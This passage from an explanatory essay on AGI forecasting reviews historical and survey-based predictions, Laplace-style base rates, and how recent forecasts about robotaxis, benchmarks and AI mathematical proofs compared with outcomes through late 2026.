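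An AI researcher who supported a date with a model counted as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general intelligence, was among the non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, was among the experts. Five people, including I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, were in both groups. Grace judged that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, but thought another thirty were doubtful for other reasons.

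Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | AGI in 10 to 25 years | AGI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

He described the data as "incredibly sparse", so a few more predictions could change any of these figures. But the groups now differ, with people who worked specifically on AGI twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may have understood the problem better, or people who already thought AGI was near may have chosen to work on it. The joke about twenty years fits AGI researchers best, since other AI researchers were almost as likely to say more than 75 years as to say 10 to 25.

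The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it does not show that experts predict AGI well. Armstrong and Sotala had a separate reason to doubt that they do, which the spreadsheet error does not affect. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when their task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in twenty years must wait twenty years, and the event will happen only once. Experts can improve their chances by making and checking short-term predictions along the way, but Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly many had not tried.

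### Do people expect AGI just before they die?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, proposed that people tend to predict that a technology which could save them from death will arrive near the end of their own lives. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. If AI forecasters do this, their predicted dates reflect their ages and hopes more than the state of the technology.

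Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. They compared the year each person could expect to die with the year that person had predicted for AGI. The two dates were within five years of each other in only 12 cases (22%), so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the law was false.

This is unsurprising if the usual prediction is about twenty years ahead. Someone who expects to live to 80 would then fit the law only if she made her prediction at about 60. If she made it at 30, she would be predicting AGI three decades before her expected death. The test does not rule out a looser bias, in which people of any age prefer dates that they will live to see.

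### A sample from a few circles

Muehlhauser raised the more basic problem that about 70% of the 65 forecasts by individuals in a later version of the collection came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Eighteen were by a close-knit group of futurists who had discussed the technological singularity on mailing lists since the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

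The people who gathered the forecasts had ties to the same circles as some of the forecasters. They worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. It had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders was among the futurists on the mailing lists. Muehlhauser suspected that people who mixed with machine-learning researchers would have collected rather different predictions.

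This matters for the peak at twenty years, because ten friends who have persuaded one another of a date add ten entries to a database but may have only one argument between them. Publication also distorts the record, since a researcher who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to write about it. Muehlhauser thought this might be why so few of the field's early sceptics left a forecast.

### What researchers say when someone asks them

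Surveys include people who would never have volunteered a prediction. In the earliest survey Muehlhauser could find, from 1972, 27% of the 67 computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years.

The fifty years from 1972 ended in 2022, so nearly three-fifths of respondents chose a period that has now run out. But the largest of the three groups has not yet been proved wrong. Good and Minsky alone would give a much more optimistic picture of the field than the survey does. The organisers did not ask how sure anyone was, so nobody can tell whether the 27% were confident or guessing.

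Muehlhauser found no further survey until 2005. In 2012 and 2013, two researchers surveyed four groups of experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. Since 2016, the main series of surveys has been the one Grace leads at AI Impacts. The table shows the year by which its respondents' combined forecast gave each outcome a 50% chance.

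| Survey | Researchers who answered | Machines outperform people at every task | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Machine-learning researchers surveyed by a different team in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* expected many specific milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had.

These samples are much broader than the collection of published predictions. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited people who had published at any of six leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They wrote to about 20,000 researchers and paid the 15% who took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on its dangers would have no special reason to reply.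 About a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the results. The team did find a bias towards later dates, because researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to answer, and those who did answer expected human-level machines earlier than the rest.

The right-hand columns of the table are harder to defend. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation of labour as the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to fill every occupation. The two dates should therefore be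 close together, yet they were 104 years apart in the 2022 survey and 69 years apart in 2023. The organisers assigned questions to respondents at random, so differences between the people answering don't plausibly explain the gap. Many respondents can't have had a settled date in mind before they read the question.

Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. The organisers asked some respondents for the chance of AGI by a given year, and others for the year by which that chance would reach a given level. Someone with a clear view would give matching answers to both. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

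An analyst then has to combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst must fit a curve through each person's three points and then merge thousands of curves into one, and that both steps require judgement. For example, if three people expect AGI in 2030, 2050 and 2200, their median is 2050 but their average is 2093. The method of merging affects the result more when people disagree more, and AI Impacts stresses that individual respondents disagreed a lot.

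The median forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wording barely changed, so it can't explain the shift. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and researchers had good reason to revise their views after seeing it. But the organisers also widened the pool from two publication venues to six, so some of the change may come from asking different people. Whatever the cause, a median that moves 13 years in 14 months is too unstable for plans that depend on getting the decade right. Grace herself advises treating the answers as rough estimates.

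AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent figures from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and others. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. In April and May 2026 the organisers asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

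The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was slightly earlier, at 2047. The condition is easy to miss. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% removes it, which gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, and an even chance by the late 2050s.

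A forecaster's employer can make more difference than any of this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked its staff and the American public the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Anthropic's employees see new models early and use them all day, so they may know something the public doesn't. They also chose to join an AI company and profit if it succeeds, which may bias their predictions. Either explanation could also account for Armstrong's regrouped figures for AGI researchers.

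### What seventy years without AGI imply

A forecaster could instead ignore what anyone has predicted and look only at how long people have tried and failed. From the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 to 2026 is seventy years. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule in the eighteenth century for turning a record like this into a probability. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is:

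(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Counting each year as a trial, AGI has happened 0 times in 70, so its chance in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. If that year also passes without AGI, the chance for the following year drops to 1/73, and so on. The chance of getting through ten more years without it is therefore:

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance that AGI arrives in those ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

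The extra 1 and 2 in the rule keep it from giving a probability of zero to anything that has not happened yet. They follow from assuming, before the first trial, that every possible yearly chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. For AGI, this neutral-sounding assumption is extreme, more optimistic than even Simon was. With no trials, the rule gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), an even chance that AGI would arrive in the first year after Dartmouth. It also implies a 70/71 chance, nearly 99%, that AGI would have arrived by 2026.

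In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, generalised the rule so that the forecaster can choose the chance for the first year. If that chance is 1 in *N*, and *n* years have passed without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next *m* years is:

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule sets *N* to 2. Davidson preferred a first-year chance of about 1 in 300 (*N* = 300), based on how often people succeed at ambitious technical goals. The result depends on this starting value. With Davidson's, and with *n* at 70 and *m* at 10, it is 10/379, or under 3%.

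| Chance assumed for the first year | Chance of AGI in the first ten years, as seen in 1956 | Chance of AGI in the next ten years, as seen in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 11.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 (Davidson) | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

After seventy years of failure, a forecaster who began with Laplace's assumption should lower the estimated chance of AGI within ten years from 91% to 12%. With Davidson's assumption, the estimate falls only from 3.2% to 2.6%, because someone who thought AGI might well take centuries is not surprised to have waited seventy years. However hopeful the starting assumption, the formula now cannot give more than 12.5% for the next ten years. Below that limit, the result depends mostly on a number the forecaster chose before looking at the record.

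The unit of counting is also a choice. Treating each year as one trial gives 1975, when AI was a small academic field, the same weight as 2026. Davidson also tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years. If AI research doubles every ten years, the next ten years will contain as much of it as all the years before. If the past still counts as 70 units, the next ten years then count as another 70. For the same record of failure, Laplace's rule now gives 70/141, or about 50%, and a first-unit chance of 1 in 300 gives 70/439, or about 16%.

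Neither 12% nor 3% is based on what AI systems can do, and knowing how a process works can move an estimate a long way up or down. For a woman who has been pregnant for 39 weeks, Laplace's rule would give a chance of 1/41, about 2.4%, that she will have her baby in the next week, because she has not had it in any of the previous 39. A midwife would put the chance much higher, because she knows how long pregnancies last. The rule would also give 2.4% to a man who has waited 39 weeks for a letter from a firm that closed last year, though the letter will almost certainly not come.

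The figures are still useful as a starting point for someone who hasn't yet looked at the technology. The panel gave roughly a 20% chance by 2039, which is 13 years away. For the same period, Laplace's rule gives 15% and Davidson's starting value gives 3%. An expert who started from Davidson's 3% and arrived at the panel's 20% must think that present systems, or the effort now going into them, have raised the probability about sixfold. Judging whether they have requires evidence about the systems, which the seventy-year record doesn't provide.

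### The boy who cried wolf

Muehlhauser began his study because he had encountered the view that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, so today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. People often illustrate this view with Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who raises so many false alarms that the villagers ignore him when the wolf does come.

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers were right to stop trusting the boy but wrong to treat his cries as a sign that they were safe. Suppose a wolf comes on 5% of nights. If the boy always cries when there is a wolf and also cries on half of the other nights, a cry raises the chance of a wolf from 5% to about 10%. If he cries every night, the chance stays at 5%. A cry would lower the chance only if he were more likely to cry when there was no wolf than when there was one.

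The same holds for AGI. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 15%, based on what current systems can do, and then hears a chief executive promise it in two. If chief executives would make that promise whether or not AGI was near, she should stay at 15%, and the failure of earlier promises gives her no reason to go down to 5%. But someone whose belief came from such promises has to rely on his other evidence once he learns how they have turned out. If he has none, his estimate may be a figure like Davidson's or Laplace's.

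The record also looks worse than it is, because until AGI exists, every prediction whose date has passed must have failed. All fifteen expired predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had failed, and they would have failed whether AGI was then five years away or five hundred. Predictions that were too late cannot be counted as errors until AGI arrives.

Failed predictions count heavily against the methods that produced them. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people can often schedule fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, which they can't. Many forecasters have argued that AGI will come when computers match the brain's processing power. That argument holds only if no new ideas are needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left out this step. McCarthy had recognised the need for new ideas by 1977, when he said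 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AGI. Someone who was sure of 2045 should therefore take both 2030 and 2090 more seriously. Critics of AI forecasts tend to take the conclusion as advice to expect a longer wait, which overlooks the earlier dates.

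How far the old failures should lower belief in a new prediction therefore depends on how the predictor arrived at it. If a researcher says "twenty years" because it feels about right, the prediction deserves little weight, because that method has often failed. Predictions that extend a measured trend in what AI systems can do have a different record, and they can err by being too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that progress had been faster than the trend-based forecasts he published in March 2025.

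## How have recent predictions turned out, and what is predicted now?

Nobody can score a recent forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes. But researchers and executives have made narrower predictions since about 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests, and many of these can now be checked. Predictions that machines would soon take over a whole occupation have mostly been too early, while predictions of when AI would reach high scores on hard tests, or prove results in mathematics, have mostly been too late.

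### Drivers, radiologists and programmers

In 2016 Ford announced that by 2021 it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals working for ride-hailing services. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told investors that his company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true, and Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022.

Driverless taxis now operate on a commercial scale, several years later than predicted. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars still had trouble with unusual situations. That month California barred them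 from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide.

Most Americans who hail a ride still get a human driver. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* puts the driverless share of American ride-hailing trips at 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, when Waymo was giving roughly 150,000 rides a week. If the total number of trips has not changed much, the current half a million driverless rides a week are a little under 1%. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's standing panel expected the share to reach 7.3% in 2027, which would require about eight times as many rides as now. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the institute, expected 2.2%. He compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies have to expand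 city by city and deal with "regulation after regulation".

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Lohr (2025) reported in the New York Times's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI widely on its scans, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's remark. Hinton told the paper that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, so a forecast about reading scans was a poor basis for predicting what would happen to their jobs.

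In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. He did not say whose code. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes an expert who took him to mean all coding in the United States and called the forecast "a fantastic dud". On that reading he was wrong. The best evidence in his favour comes from Anthropic alone. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, according to the company's securities filing of October 2026, Claude had written over 90% of the code its staff contributed that September. That was eighteen months after Amodei spoke, although the company may have passed 90% earlier. Engineers who build a coding model are also likely to use it more than programmers at a bank or a hospital do.

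Todd scored several groups of forecasters against eighteen months of progress and found that company leaders were almost the only group that had been too optimistic, and their error was slight. In his view, people would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. The rule does not work for every prediction. In December 2024 Musk thought it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, and it did not.

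### Go and the tournament of 2022

People who knew the board game Go made the opposite mistake. A Go player usually has several times as many legal moves as a chess player, so a program can't search far ahead by brute force. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, told *Wired* that he guessed ten years, but that he did not like making predictions. Nick Bostrom also suggested about a decade that year, by extending the trend of programs gaining roughly one grade of skill a year.

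In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. The trend had been a poor guide because DeepMind changed the method. It trained neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves, so the program had far fewer possibilities to search.

A much larger test of forecasters began in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the tournament offered rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts because the organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change one another's minds. By mid-2025 the organisers knew the outcomes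 of 38 of the 172 questions.

Four of those outcomes concerned what AI systems could do. Three were scores on tests called MATH (competition problems), MMLU (school and university subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened.

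| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four outcomes in the table depended on language models improving quickly, and a forecaster who didn't expect that would have missed them all, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Even so, the experts gave Olympiad gold nearly four times the chance that the superforecasters did, so general forecasting skill did not make up for knowing less about the field.

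The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. So general pessimism about new technology can't explain the errors on AI.

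The organisers also compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual and perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend. These results cover all 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, where a mechanical rule does well. On the AI questions, anyone who assumed no change would have been badly wrong.

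Accuracy on these short-term questions was not associated with any particular view of the risks by 2100, so we can't use the scores to judge whose long-range beliefs deserve more trust. Another set of questions will be resolved in 2030. For one of these, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

### What experts expected of AI in mathematics

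In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That year Murphy and colleagues asked their panel of 339 experts how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help to. About a third of the panel worked on policy, slightly fewer in computer science, and the rest in economics and industry.

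The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, and that the world would see the result in a year or a year and a half. Sceptics distrusted "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". They also argued that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career and needs new concepts. One mathematician on the panel wrote that the new results AI had produced so far "would be very easy for top working mathematicians".

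Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Hassabis's remark influenced his later figures most, and he had to decide whether Hassabis was "a serious person or not". He gave only 2% for 2027 because, under the prize rules, the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication and then requires general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers a problem solved.

### What AI proved in 2026

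In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff had told a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Claude soon gave up on the conjecture and turned to a related problem, proving that at least 67.2% of the points lie where Riemann expected, up from 41.6%. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was impressed, but told Scientific American (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*) that there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to a proof of the hypothesis.

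On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled a different Millennium problem. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether they allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed at some point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and proved that they do. Another model then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians working in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed without AI. An OpenAI researcher said the computing cost several million dollars.

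Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Maynard may have been right about the approaches he had seen in August, since Alpöge's published timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October, one of more than 700 it released that day.

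Even people who had seen the Navier-Stokes problem solved did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the dates predicted on the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Who | When they made the forecast | What they forecast | Date or probability |
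|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median) |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | DeepMind helps solve a Millennium problem | Within a year and a half |
| Panel of Murphy and colleagues | 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 |
| Todd | 2025 | The same | 7% by 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 2040s |
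| Superforecasters | 2026 | Another Millennium problem falls by the end of the year | 10% |
| Tao | October 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI's help | 2050 |
| Metaculus | November 2026 | Anyone settles the Riemann hypothesis | 2035 |

Hassabis came closest, missing the date by about two months, although it was OpenAI that solved the problem. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with foreseeing the progress in mathematics in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

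Some of the other forecasters have an excuse. Many people on Metaculus don't keep their predictions up to date, so Mowshowitz thinks that in November they really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035. The expert panel's question depends on what the Clay Institute reports. The institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process was "deliberately unhurried". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, it called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but expected that reaching the human understanding it requires would be arduous. The panel's question for 2027 could therefore still resolve as "no", more than a year after computers checked both proofs.

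The prize rules explain the 10% for 2027 much better than the 20% for 2030. A proof published as late as 2028 could have met the two-year rule in time, and the median expert still thought it unlikely. The rules cannot account for the AI researchers' median of 2054.

### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasters did better when they looked only one year ahead and could extend a measured trend. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its followers to predict several figures for the end of that year. 421 people answered, and Epoch AI published the results. The respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so two of the tests have two starting scores.

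| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
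| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because the forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing scores that would make their models look dangerous. OpenAI also raised its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The forecasters had given that only a 30% chance.

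The respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them a starting figure that was several months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. This is the opposite of the mistake about radiologists and taxis, since people who were already enthusiastic about AI underestimated how fast customers would pay for it.

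Forecasts over longer periods were less accurate, even for the same test. In 2025 the median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. Todd, who was on the panel and more optimistic than most, expected 97% by then. By September 2026 the score was 94%. Todd attributes part of his error to uncertainty about whether a recent acceleration would last. He had often forecast a midpoint between the old trend and the faster new one, but the faster trend continued.

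### Forecasts of AGI at the end of 2026

Several well-known forecasters have brought their dates forward. In August 2025, Hassabis expected something he could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years. By October 2026, Kanchwala reported, his estimate was two to three years. He still meant a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he gave no probability.

In November, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is a lower bar than the one Hassabis sets. If it arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's estimated gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI would put full AGI between 2030 and 2033, so Hassabis may well be the more optimistic of the two.

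The same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

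Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for later dates for AGI, took part on 27 November in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

| Who | What they are forecasting | When, or how likely |
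|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100, and if so, 2050 (median) |

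Someone could hold both Legg's 65% and Erdil's 20%, because a machine could do what a typical person does at a desk and still be far from outperforming every expert. Patel and Erdil do disagree, at least about how likely AI is to overtake the best human experts within a few years.

The panel's forecast is the oldest in the table. Its members answered in April and May 2026, before either of the year's major proofs, and they may give earlier dates when the institute next asks. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues had asked the panel about a scenario for 2030 in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops cures for cancer by itself. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. The paper first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. The institute changed the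 wording after a critic objected in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), because a forecast of how many colleagues will agree with a statement is not the probability that it is true.

Patel was explicitly reacting to the results in mathematics. Everyone in the field had seen them, so the others who brought their dates forward may all have been reacting to them too. It therefore matters how much those results should change a forecast of AGI.

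### From proofs to AGI

Mathematics suits present AI systems unusually well. A program like Lean can check whether a proof works, so a system can try many ideas and lose only computing time on those that fail. Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work before reaching the August result. A manager who reorganises a department can't test hundreds of versions, and may not find out for years whether the one she chose worked. Williams suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models may still struggle to plan a wedding.

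Mowshowitz quotes a more alarming conclusion from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including research on AI itself. A researcher with an idea for training a model can try it and measure whether the model improves. Häggström agrees that mathematical ability has much in common with the skills of AI research. If they are right, AI could first improve the methods people use to build AI, and the improved systems could then learn the rest, such as planning weddings.

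The disagreement is partly about how much of AI research a computer can check. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench, which are meant to resemble AI research, give quick feedback and involve few things happening at once. Real research projects may involve millions of lines of code, and their designers have to decide what is worth testing. Models outscored human experts on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, but a model that does so might still be unable to run such a project alone.

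The gap between ability and use that delayed the robotaxis also affects other AI systems. Todd agreed with most forecasters in 2025 that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and by October 2026 it had not. Patel once observed that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. Revenue is the best evidence against him, since it exceeded both groups' expectations. But customers will pay for help with some of their work, so a company can earn a great deal from a system that still needs people to do the rest.

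In the AI Digest survey, the accuracy of respondents' benchmark forecasts gave hardly any reason to prefer earlier or later dates for human-level machine intelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents were roughly right about benchmarks and had a median date of 2030, which "would naively indicate" that 2030 was on track. But those who expected human-level machine intelligence after 2030 had forecast the year's results about as well as those who expected it sooner. Forecasters can agree about scores and disagree about what they mean. For example, Epoch AI says this accounts for much of the disagreement between Erdil and Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose median for AGI was around 2031, so both could predict next year's scores correctly and still expect AGI years apart.

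## Why have so many confident predictions been made?

Simon, Minsky and Good knew as much about computers as almost anyone alive, but their predictions of when machines would match people were still decades too early. Later writers have blamed the forecasters' psychology, the way laboratories raise money and the habits of journalists, among other things. A good explanation has to account for confidence as well as error, because a forecaster who knows very little could say so. It also has to allow for the recent forecasts that predicted advances later than they came.

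### What people find hard

Many of the founders of AI worked on chess and mathematical proof, which educated people find difficult. In an account Muehlhauser quotes, the expert systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled a belief that anyone who understood great chess would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". If that were true, a program that played decent chess would be well on the way to matching the rest of human intelligence.

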